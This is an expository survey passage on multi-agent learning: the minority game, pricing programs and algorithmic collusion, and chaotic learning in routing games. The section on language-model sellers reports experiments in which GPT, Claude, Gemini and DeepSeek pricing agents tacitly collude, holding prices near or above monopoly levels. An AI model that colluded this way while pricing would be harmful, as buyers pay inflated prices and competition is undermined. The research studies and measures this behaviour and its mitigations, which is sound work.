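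In Huberman and Hogg's model, the swings came from old information. Here all the agents know the latest result, and they overshoot because there are too many of them for the number of different ways they can respond. The swings grow in proportion to the population, whereas they would grow only with its square root if the agents chose by tossing coins.

Herding also removes any pattern that the agents could use. In games where agents remembered four rounds, Savit and colleagues found that the last four results did not help predict the next winning side, and no agent won more than half the time in the long run. The last five results did help predict it, but the agents could remember only four.

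Above the critical ratio, some agents win more than half the time and the group as a whole does better than coin-tossers. Many agents are "frozen", meaning they stop switching because one of their strategies is always ahead. According to the exact solution, about two thirds of agents are frozen at the critical ratio. All the agents are as selfish as before, but their strategies now differ enough for their choices to offset each other. When memory is very long, each agent's strategies are nearly unrelated to anyone else's, and the group's performance approaches that of independent coin-tossers.

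### Crowds and anticrowds

Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, explain all three regimes by counting how many agents use opposite strategies. Two strategies are opposite if they prescribe different sides for every history. Agents using the same strategy form a crowd that moves together, and those using its opposite form an "anticrowd" that always goes the other way. If n agents are in the crowd and n′ in the anticrowd, most of their choices cancel out and only the difference affects the total. Adding up the contributions of all pairs of opposite strategies gives

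Variance = sum over all pairs of ¼ × (n − n′)²

For example, suppose 100 agents each use one of two opposite strategies. The variance is zero if they split 50 to 50, 25 if they split 55 to 45 (the same as for 100 coin-tossers), and 100 if they split 60 to 40.

The formula treats different pairs of opposite strategies as unrelated. Hart and colleagues make this possible by using a reduced set of strategies in which any two are either opposite or uncorrelated, which leaves the fluctuations essentially unchanged. For m = 2, the set has eight strategies in four pairs, and the strategy with the most virtual points is always the opposite of the one with the fewest. With 101 agents and two strategies each, about 24 agents use the top strategy, since everyone who holds it plays it. Only the one or two agents with nothing better use the bottom one. The crowd therefore has almost no anticrowd to offset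 it, and the estimated standard deviation is about 14, nearly three times the coin-tossing level. Hart and colleagues treat this as an upper estimate.

When m is 5 or 6, the opposite of the most popular strategy is usually popular too, so the agents using one largely cancel out the agents using the other. When m is 10, there are 2,048 strategies for 101 agents, so hardly any agent has a counterpart using the opposite strategy.

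The formula matched simulations closely for every memory length, but for that test Hart and colleagues took the number of agents using each strategy from the simulation. The match therefore shows that cancellation accounts for the fluctuations, but it does not explain the crowd sizes. Their separate estimates of crowd sizes explain most of what this test leaves unexplained.

### Ways to stop the herding

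Lowering the learning rate can reduce herding. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a simpler version of the game in which agents ignore the history and keep a running score for each side. If all agents start with the same score, each round multiplies any small imbalance by roughly 1 − Γ, where Γ is the learning rate. The imbalance dies out if Γ is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. In the full game, always playing the highest-scoring strategy amounts to a very high learning rate. Agents that sometimes play another strategy herd less, although this makes no difference above the critical ratio.

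Correcting the error in the virtual points is even more effective. If agents account even slightly for their own effect on the result, they stop herding, and in the simpler game they reach an equilibrium in which the minority is as large as possible. Chakraborti and colleagues caution that agents may struggle to estimate this effect exactly.

Another method uses no strategies. Winners stay, and each loser switches with a probability chosen to make the next split as even as possible. If 61 of 101 agents are on side A, each of the 61 should switch with probability 10/61, which on average moves ten agents and leaves 51 against 50. The split evens out extremely fast, but every agent has to know the size of the population and of the last crowd.

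Replacing unsuccessful agents can help or do harm. Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best. Fluctuations shrank over time when they changed one of the copy's strategies at random, but exact copying eventually produced a population of clones that wasted much of the available reward. Owners of competing programs run the same risk if they all copy the most successful one.

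### Experiments with people

People often do better at the minority game than players who choose by coin toss. In *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2002) had groups of five people play 100 rounds. At most two players could win each round, and five coin-tossers would produce 1.56 winners on average. The human groups did better than this on average in every version of the experiment. Many players tended to repeat their previous choice. Showing players what each of the others had done did not significantly improve the results, but *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (Devetag, 2007) reports that showing them more past rounds did seem to help.

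Kets reviews these and similar experiments, including some in which people chose between two roads. Average numbers quickly came close to equilibrium, but individuals kept switching and large fluctuations persisted. Standard theories of learning predict that people will settle down, so these results favour the minority game. One road experiment also showed signs of crowds and anticrowds, as some drivers changed roads after meeting congestion while others stayed because they expected everyone else to move. However, the experimenters could not classify 42% of the participants, so the evidence that opposing rules produced the balance is incomplete. Mori and Johnson also cite human experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which the numbers oscillated and often reached extremes.

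Laureti and colleagues ran online games in which one volunteer played against 94 programs. Hundreds of people took part, each choosing among markets of different difficulty. In the three markets below the critical ratio, the volunteers almost always finished first. In the two easiest, they exploited patterns one round longer than the programs could remember. A good player also made the easiest market less volatile, which increased the programs' scores.

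Above the critical ratio, most people finished in the lower half of the ranking, though they did better than random players. They mostly ignored the history and repeated their last choice about 80% of the time. In these markets, the programs had longer memories and the fluctuations were smaller, so the experiment cannot show which difference made it harder for people to do well.

### What the models leave out

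The agents in Arthur's model and in the minority game cannot communicate. If they could, they might take turns, which would give everyone a fair share. Kets mentions some evidence from small road experiments that people learn to take turns without talking, but considers this unlikely in large groups.

Every agent also has equal weight, whereas a real market may contain one trader as large as a thousand others. *Diversity of scales makes an advantage* (2014) gives the agents unequal weights and finds that the critical ratio still exists, but the agents no longer do best there.

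Agents in the standard minority game have to play every round, even though most of them lose each time. In a version that Chakraborti and colleagues consider, agents can sit out, and those with long enough memories all eventually stop playing. To keep the game going, physicists added "producers", which trade for reasons other than speculation and so give the others something to gain. Large fluctuations then tend to follow one another, as they do in financial markets.

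Finally, no agent in either model can change the rules by altering the payoffs, adding capacity or shutting another agent out. Those rules can matter as much as the agents' strategies. When Challet and Zhang made the reward larger for smaller numbers of winners, the 1,001 agents tended to divide unevenly, with fewer of them on the winning side, instead of clustering around an even split.

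## Pricing programs: from price wars to tacit collusion, 1998 to 2026

Customers are a limited resource too, because two sellers cannot make the same sale. By the late 1990s, some online shops used programs that adjusted prices to compete for customers. Greenwald and Kephart, in *Shopbots and Pricebots*, describe an early one at the bookseller books.com. When a customer asked about a book, the program looked up the price at three larger rivals and undercut the cheapest, typically by 1% of the retail price.

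Jeffrey Kephart, who had earlier simulated computational ecosystems with Hogg and Huberman, was by then at IBM. He and his colleagues wanted to know what would happen if every seller used such a program.

### How a price war repeats itself

Greenwald and Kephart (1999) simulate five sellers of one product. Each unit costs 0.50 to make, and no buyer will pay more than 1. Three quarters of the buyers compare all the prices and choose the cheapest, and the rest pick a seller at random. From time to time, each seller looks at the current prices and sets its own to earn the highest immediate profit, as if its rivals would never react. The smallest possible price cut is 0.002.

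Suppose all five sellers charge 1. Each serves a fifth of the buyers and earns 0.10 per unit sold across the whole market. A seller that cuts its price to 0.998 attracts all the buyers who compare prices and keeps its fifth of the others, so it serves 80% of the market and earns 0.398. Another seller then does best by charging 0.996, and so on.

The undercutting stops because a seller can always go back to charging 1, where it serves only the 5% of buyers who happen to pick it and earns 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. Undercutting with a price p earns 0.80 × (p − 0.50), which is less than 0.025 once p is below 0.53125. At that point the next seller returns to 1, and the others follow until one cheap seller is left. That seller does best by raising its price to 0.998, just below the rest, and the undercutting resumes.

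| Moment | Lowest price | Profit of the cheapest seller | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After the first cut | 0.998 | 0.398 | 0.025 |
| After 100 cuts | 0.800 | 0.240 | about 0.015 |
| After 234 cuts | 0.532 | 0.026 | about 0.002 |
| The others have jumped back to 1 | 0.532 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| The last seller moves up | 0.998 | 0.398 | 0.025 |

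This limit cycle arises because each seller sets its price as if current prices will stay the same, which they don't. Late information is not the cause, since every seller knows the current prices. The market has no equilibrium with fixed prices, only one in which sellers draw their prices at random and earn about 0.025 each. The sellers in the price war earned more, 0.0515 on average, because prices spend as much time near the top of the range as near the bottom. A cartel would have earned 0.10.

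A much simpler program did better still. It used no information about rivals and kept moving its price in the same direction until its profit fell, then reversed direction. When five sellers used it, their prices drifted up almost to the monopoly price and each earned 0.084. Greenwald and Kephart called this tacit collusion and pointed out that it was legal because the sellers did not communicate.

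A market of simple pricing programs would not last if owners could choose their programs freely. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald tested mixtures of programs in *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (2000). When all five sellers used the simple program, each earned 0.0387. When one switched to undercutting, it earned 0.0690 and the other four fell to 0.0225 each. Every owner therefore has a reason to switch, but once all five have switched, each earns 0.0337, less than before.

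Owners would also want faster programs, because the seller that changed its price most often earned the most. Kephart and colleagues expected an arms race that would overload price-comparison sites. If Amazon checked a million titles a day and each comparison took 20 seconds, a site would be handling several hundred of Amazon's requests at any moment. They suggested that the sites charge for each comparison.

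### Sellers that look ahead

Gerald Tesauro and Kephart found that even slight lookahead could shorten or end the price wars. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the total reward to expect from each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program moves the matching estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation.

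In Kephart and colleagues' two-seller tests, profit counted half as much with each step into the future. A Q-learning seller first faced a rival that always chose the price that maximised its immediate profit. The learner undercut its rival until the rival's price fell below 0.196, then dropped its own price straight to 0.037. The rival could gain nothing from another cut, so it jumped back to the monopoly price of 0.50. By skipping the least profitable part of the price war, the learner raised its own average profit from 0.089 to 0.109, and its rival's to 0.108.

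When two Q-learning sellers competed, prices never fell below 0.44, and profits rose to 0.125 and 0.117. The sellers' behaviour did not quite settle, because each seller kept changing the other's conditions as it learned.

The IBM researchers saw price wars as a problem that foresight might solve. But the outcome they considered better for sellers left buyers paying close to the monopoly price. Over the next two decades, economists and competition authorities came to worry more about programs learning not to undercut each other than about endless price wars.

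### Q-learning sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning sellers loose in a market that economists often use to study collusion. The products differ slightly, so a small price cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. Each seller knows both prices from the previous period and learns its own profit. It has no information about demand and cannot communicate. It picks one of 15 prices, at random to begin with and then increasingly by choosing the one with the highest estimate in its table. After each period it updates one of the table's 3,375 entries:

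new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best estimate in the new situation is 5.20. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94) = 5.04.

The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

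Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and gives each seller a profit of 0.223. The monopoly price is about 1.92 and gives each a profit of 0.337. A seller that earns 0.32 has a Δ of 85%, because its profit is 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The Q-learning sellers reached a Δ between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and amount of experimentation that the researchers tried.

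Badly designed programs might keep prices high because they fail to learn that a cut would be profitable, so high prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing cuts. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AIs Quickly Learn to Collude* (2019), they explain that their sellers punished larger price cuts more heavily, and that the punishment ended after a limited time as prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

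The market's demand formula shows why this works. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts to 1.66, its profit rises from 0.34 to 0.41 for one period. If both then charge 1.47 for a single period, the seller that cut its price earns only 0.22, so it has gained 0.07 and lost 0.11.

As a check, the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment possible or worthwhile. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. When the researchers cut the weight on future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse list of permitted prices could account for most of what remained. The high prices therefore depended on memory and on the weight given to future profits, as the theory of collusion predicts.

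### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the stations' prices to study the software's effect. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose behaviour showed the sudden, lasting changes that automated pricing would cause. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

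Stations that adopt may differ from those that do not, for example because they expect better business. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters as an instrument, meaning a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not otherwise affect its margin.

In a 2020 working paper on the study, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when one station adopted and rose by 28% when both did.

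Margins rose only when both stations in a competing pair had the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them. If it had simply forecast demand better or reduced costs, a station with no competitors should also have profited from it, and so should the only adopter in a pair.

The study cannot show how this happened. The researchers inferred adoption from prices, so they could not tell whether two neighbouring stations used independent programs or the same one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article based on the study, also discusses a supplier acting as a hub for collusion among the firms that use its software.

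### When one seller is faster

Prices can also rise without punishment. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others (summarised in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 42 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, the equilibrium price is 14 and each earns 392. If instead one reprices every hour and the other once a week, the slow seller knows that the fast one will respond to each price increase of 1 by raising its own price by 0.25. The slow seller therefore loses fewer sales when it raises its price than it would if both set prices at the same time. Its best price is 15, and the fast seller responds with 14.25. The slow seller then earns 393.75 and the fast one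 about 406.

Neither seller is punishing the other or making a mistake, so a regulator looking for signs of collusion would find none. The slow seller has no reason to match its rival's speed, because that would bring both back to 392. Kephart and colleagues, by contrast, expected slower sellers to speed up, because the fastest seller in their simulations earned the most. The German duopolies do not obviously fit Brown and MacKay's result, since margins there did not change when only one station had the software.

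### Language-model sellers

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no knowledge of markets, language models are trained on text that discusses pricing, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each of the two sellers had its own agent, which in each of 300 periods received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the rival was a program.

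Prices and profits consistently ended above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on a small difference in the agents' instructions. One version added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With the first version, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded it. When Fish and colleagues questioned agents given this version, the agents also answered that a lower price sells more. The wording therefore seems to have changed what the agents emphasised rather than the information they had.

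To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers restarted finished runs from an earlier point, after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had the first time. This is evidence that such notes cause higher prices, but they may explain only part of the result, because the agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences of their plans.

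Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2. The level of collusion varies by model, though. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the wording of the instructions had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price was below the competitive level.

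### When the sellers are not alike

In most of these experiments, both sellers run the same program, but rival firms are more likely to have different models, data and goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed one of these at a time. Their standard seller was a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, instructed to value future profits. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

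| The two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Did prices settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 1.80 | 22% | Yes |
| One cares only about immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% | Yes |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | Yes |
| One is a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | Yes, but slowly |
| One is a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | No |
| One is a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | No |

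For comparison, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive one. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, and suggest that regulators encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm. The table only partly supports this. Collusion weakened in most pairings, but buyers often still paid noticeably more than the competitive price. The pair with the Q-learning program that was still learning never settled, yet its reported prices were as high as those of the pair with unequal data. Its actual prices were probably higher, because the researchers averaged only the lower of the two final prices for pairs that did not settle.

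A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a similar result. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 42% with unequal data and to 36% with unequal patience, which is still above the monopoly price.

Lee compared the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. He ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows eight of the combinations, with Δ as Calvano and colleagues defined it.

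| The four sellers | Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because they set their prices too high, not because they competed. In most of their markets, prices drifted far above the monopoly price, and many customers stopped buying.

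Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets had an average Δ of 31% and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models nearly stopped reacting, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. The estimates for particular pairs are uncertain, and none is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

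Lee's sellers rarely punished undercutting. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more, and the Gemini sellers did not retaliate. With so little punishment, it is doubtful that this counts as collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition. It costs buyers just as much, but it looks easier to break. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. More capable models might detect this opportunity and start a price war, or they might also learn to punish price cuts.

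Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. Half of the runs without safeguards ended in severe collusion. According to Lee's account, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Keppo and colleagues weakened collusion most when they gave one seller a reason to undercut, prevented it from seeing its rival's prices, or replaced it with a program that did not respond to the other's attempts to keep prices stable. When they only switched to a smaller model, prices hardly changed. Buyers therefore get little protection from rival firms developing their programs separately, unless this produces a seller that behaves differently.

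None of these experiments tests different update schedules or replaces one seller's language model halfway through a run, as a real owner might. Keppo and colleagues mention that real firms update their programs at different intervals, but their closest comparison is between the two Q-learning programs, one fixed and one still learning.

Results differ on whether telling the sellers not to collude helps. In Keppo and colleagues' test with GPT-5-mini, such an instruction brought the price for two patient sellers down almost to cost. Garra found that a warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a written ban, but automatic penalties for signs of collusion reduced severe cases from 50% to 5.6%.

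### Long training, few sellers and simple demand

Sceptics object that programs collude in the laboratory because researchers give them conditions that real markets lack, including enough time. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 19 months at one price change per minute. Few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for so long. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but say that prices began to rise much earlier. This objection largely fails for language models, since Lee's Claude sellers settled on a price within 10 to 15 periods.

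A related criticism is that Q-learning sellers may charge high prices because they have not explored enough. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that this can happen. Lee also cites a study by Asker and colleagues in which the outcome depended on whether the programs also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned. Calvano and colleagues' checks with forgetful and short-sighted sellers are good evidence against this criticism for their own programs, but not for every learning program.

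A stronger objection is that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion among three or four sellers, though less than between two. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, four sellers took almost three times as long to settle as two, and five never settled. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

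Those percentages understate the price increases, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, at about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. The three sellers charged 2.00 on average, which is exactly what a monopolist would charge in that market, although they may have settled there simply because 2.00 is a round number. Five sellers competed more than two did, but they had not reached the competitive price after 1,000 periods.

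The objection about demand is harder to dismiss, because Calvano, Fish, Keppo, Garra, Lee and their colleagues all used the same demand formula, mostly with the same numbers in it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about other markets, but some studies have tested other conditions. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues added random changes in demand, which make it hard for a seller to tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand. Q-learning sellers still colluded if they had enough time to learn, but they sometimes started price wars when only demand had fallen. Fish and colleagues also found collusion with random noise, with unequal demand and in auctions, and researchers have reported similar behaviour among trading programs.

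More uncertainty can bring the price wars back. Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* studied Q-learning sellers that take turns setting prices. With moderate uncertainty, the sellers either held a steady price or had repeated price wars like those in the IBM simulations. With high uncertainty, they always had price wars, although their profits stayed above the competitive level.

The German study answers all three objections for one industry, because its stations faced real customers. But it covers software from around 2017, and its strongest result comes from markets with only two stations. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so the evidence on language-model sellers still comes from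 simulated markets.

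## When learning agents fail to settle: the mathematics, 2002 to 2026

Simulations of pricing programs show how particular programs behave in a particular market. Mathematicians have asked more generally whether a group of agents will reach an equilibrium if each keeps changing its behaviour to improve its own results. By 2019, researchers had proved that many kinds of learning agents reach equilibrium when they choose between routes on roads or computer networks, and that these equilibria waste little. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) tested both results and found that agents using a standard learning rule can swing between routes forever.

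### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose because nobody coordinates it:

Price of anarchy = (total cost in the worst equilibrium) / (lowest possible total cost)

Suppose drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. The second road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the trip lasts 60 minutes. If a planner sent half the drivers to each road, half would take 30 minutes and half 60, an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

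If delay rises linearly with traffic and each agent is a tiny part of the total, no network of any size or complexity does worse than the 4/3 in this example. When each agent makes up a noticeable share of the traffic, the ratio of average delay at equilibrium to the lowest possible average can be higher, up to 5/2. For example, suppose two agents choose between two identical routes, and the delay on a route equals the number of agents on it. In the worst equilibrium, each agent picks a route by coin toss and the average delay is 1.5, while a scheduler would put one agent on each route for a delay of 1. With N agents the ratio in this game falls to 1 + 1/N, so 100 agents have an average delay only 1% above the minimum.

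These bounds are useful only if agents reach an equilibrium. In route choice there is good reason to expect that they will, because a single quantity, called the potential, falls whenever one agent moves to a faster route. The potential cannot fall forever, so agents that move one at a time eventually stop moving. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, point out that this guarantee disappears when two or more agents move at once. If two agents share a route and both switch to the empty one, they meet again there, and they can keep switching back and forth indefinitely.

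### Two routes and a crowd of learners

Chotibut and colleagues study a large crowd that chooses between two routes in every round. Total demand is N, and a share x of it takes route one. The cost is c₁Nx on route one and c₂N(1 − x) on route two. These costs are equal at the equilibrium share, b = c₂/(c₁ + c₂), which also minimises the total cost. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, and analysing the equilibrium alone would reveal no problem.

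The agents use a common learning rule called the multiplicative weights update. Each agent has a probability of choosing each route. After every round it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. Here ε is the learning rate. All agents have the same probabilities, and the crowd is so large that the share on route one equals the probability of choosing it. This gives

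new x = x(1 − ε)^(c₁Nx) / [x(1 − ε)^(c₁Nx) + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^(c₂N(1 − x))]

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − ε)^(c₁Nx) leaves only the difference between the two costs:

new x = x / [x + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^(c₂N(1 − x) − c₁Nx)]

The exponent equals (c₁ + c₂)N(b − x). With a = (c₁ + c₂)N × ln(1/(1 − ε)), the rule becomes

new x = x / [x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))]

The number *a* combines total demand and the learning rate, and it measures how strongly the crowd reacts to a difference in cost. If demand doubles, *a* doubles too.

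To see whether the equilibrium is stable, suppose x is slightly away from b. The next gap is roughly the current gap multiplied by the slope of the rule at b, and differentiating gives

slope at b = 1 − ab(1 − b)

If the slope is between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If it is negative, the crowd overshoots to the other side of b in each round. Once the slope falls below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last, so the equilibrium is stable only while

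a < 2 / (b(1 − b))

The limit on a is 8 for an even split and about 9.5 when 70% of the agents should take route one. With an even split, c₁ + c₂ = 1 and a learning rate of 1%, a reaches 8 when demand is about 796. With a learning rate of 0.1%, it reaches 8 when demand is about 8,000. For any fixed learning rate, however small, a large enough demand pushes a past the limit.

The table follows the share on route one in three cases, always starting from 0.4.

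| Round | a = 4, b = 0.5 | a = 10, b = 0.5 | a = 20, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.644 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.190 | 0.356 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.839 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.579 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 0.145 and 0.855 in turn | 0.129, 1.000 and 0.971 in turn |

With a = 4 the crowd settles almost immediately. With a = 10 the swings grow until they reach a limit cycle of two rounds. Chotibut and colleagues prove that, for an even split, this happens whenever a is above 8, from all but a few special starting points. The cycle widens as a increases, and at a = 20 more than 99% of the agents crowd onto one route and then all move to the other. Late information caused the swings in Huberman and Hogg's model, but it is not the cause here, because the agents always know the costs of the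 latest round.

If the equilibrium is not an even split, a large enough a always leads to chaos in a precise sense. The main step in the proof is finding a cycle of three rounds. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a rule of this type with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length, and infinitely many starting points from which the motion never settles into any cycle. A typical starting point still need not lead to chaos. In the last column of the table, chaotic paths exist, but the path from 0.4 and those that start close to it end in the three-round cycle. In simulations by Chotibut and colleagues with b = 0.7, the crowd went from a steady share to cycles of two rounds, then four, and finally to chaotic motion as a increased.

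The main results extend to more than two routes, to costs that rise faster than traffic, and to agents that differ from one another.

### Averages that look efficient

However wildly the crowd swings, the share on route one averages exactly b in the long run. The reason is easiest to see if the rule is written in terms of the odds of choosing route one:

ln(new x / (1 − new x)) = ln(x / (1 − x)) − a(x − b)

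Over a complete cycle the odds return to where they started, so the changes must add up to zero, which is possible only if the average of x is b. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average is also b for chaotic paths.

Each route's average cost over time therefore also equals its equilibrium cost. In the example with a = 10, let a route that carries everyone cost 1. Each route then costs 0.5 on average, just as it would in equilibrium, so an operator who checked only the average delay on each route would notice nothing unusual. But most agents are always on the crowded route. In each round, 85.5% of them pay 0.855 and the rest pay 0.145, which makes 0.75 on average. They pay 50% more than they would in equilibrium. In general,

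actual average cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b))

For the three-round cycle in the table, the agents' cost is 78% higher than necessary. For an even split, the ratio of actual to minimum cost approaches 2 as demand grows, the worst any behaviour could produce.

In the same example, an agent that always took route one would have an average cost of only 0.5, so the learners do worse than an agent that never learns. Regret is the difference between an agent's cost and what its best fixed choice would have cost. Price-of-anarchy bounds also apply to agents that never reach equilibrium, as long as their average regret shrinks to zero, but in this example it does not.

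Owners who noticed this could reduce the swings by giving their agents fixed routes. With a = 10, if a fifth of agents had fixed routes, split evenly between the two, the rest would react like a crowd with a = 8, and the swings would die out. The model leaves out this slower adaptation by owners, so it may overstate how long swings would last when owners check the results.

### Identical agents and slightly different ones

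Palaiopanos and colleagues had already found limit cycles and chaos with only two agents. Their simplest example has two identical routes, and the delay on each is half the number of agents using it. The learning rate is extremely high, at about 0.99995. If both agents start with the same probabilities, the calculation is the same as for a crowd with a = 10, and the agents end up in the same two-round cycle. They then choose the same route as each other 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin.

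The cycle depends on the agents being identical. Suppose one starts by choosing route one 40% of the time and the other 41% of the time. After five updates, the first chooses it 0.4% of the time and the second 99.6% of the time, so they almost never use the same route. The small initial difference grows because each agent's behaviour affects the other's costs.

In a large crowd, no single agent noticeably affects the costs, so differences between agents persist without growing. These differences still help, because an agent that nearly always takes the same route hardly reacts to costs. If half the agents choose route one with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9, the limit on a rises from 8 to about 22. Differences between agents prevented herding in the minority game for a similar reason.

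Palaiopanos and colleagues also show that a small change to the learning rule can guarantee an equilibrium. If agents multiply each probability by 1 − ε × cost, instead of by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost, they converge in every game of this type, even with different learning rates. In the two-agent example, identical agents that start at 0.40 go to 0.50 in a single step. The guarantee holds only if 1 − ε × cost always stays positive. In a crowd, the highest possible cost grows with demand, so agents need to know roughly how bad congestion can get and keep their learning rates low enough.

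### Learning in games with random payoffs

Route choice has a potential function that guides agents towards equilibrium, at least if they move one at a time. Many competitive games have no such function. In rock-paper-scissors, whenever one agent favours an option, the other has a reason to change, and the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each option a third of the time.

In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer studied two learning agents playing a version of this game. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains their result. When one agent's gain is always the other's loss, the learning process conserves a certain quantity, as planetary motion conserves energy, so the agents circle the equilibrium and never reach it. Some starting points lead to regular orbits and others to chaos, and the two kinds are so finely mixed that nobody can tell in advance which will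 occur.

Whether chaos appears depends on the details of the game. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports no chaos when two agents play the classic version, but chaos when three agents each play both of the others. Sato and colleagues had changed the classic game by attaching payoffs to ties.

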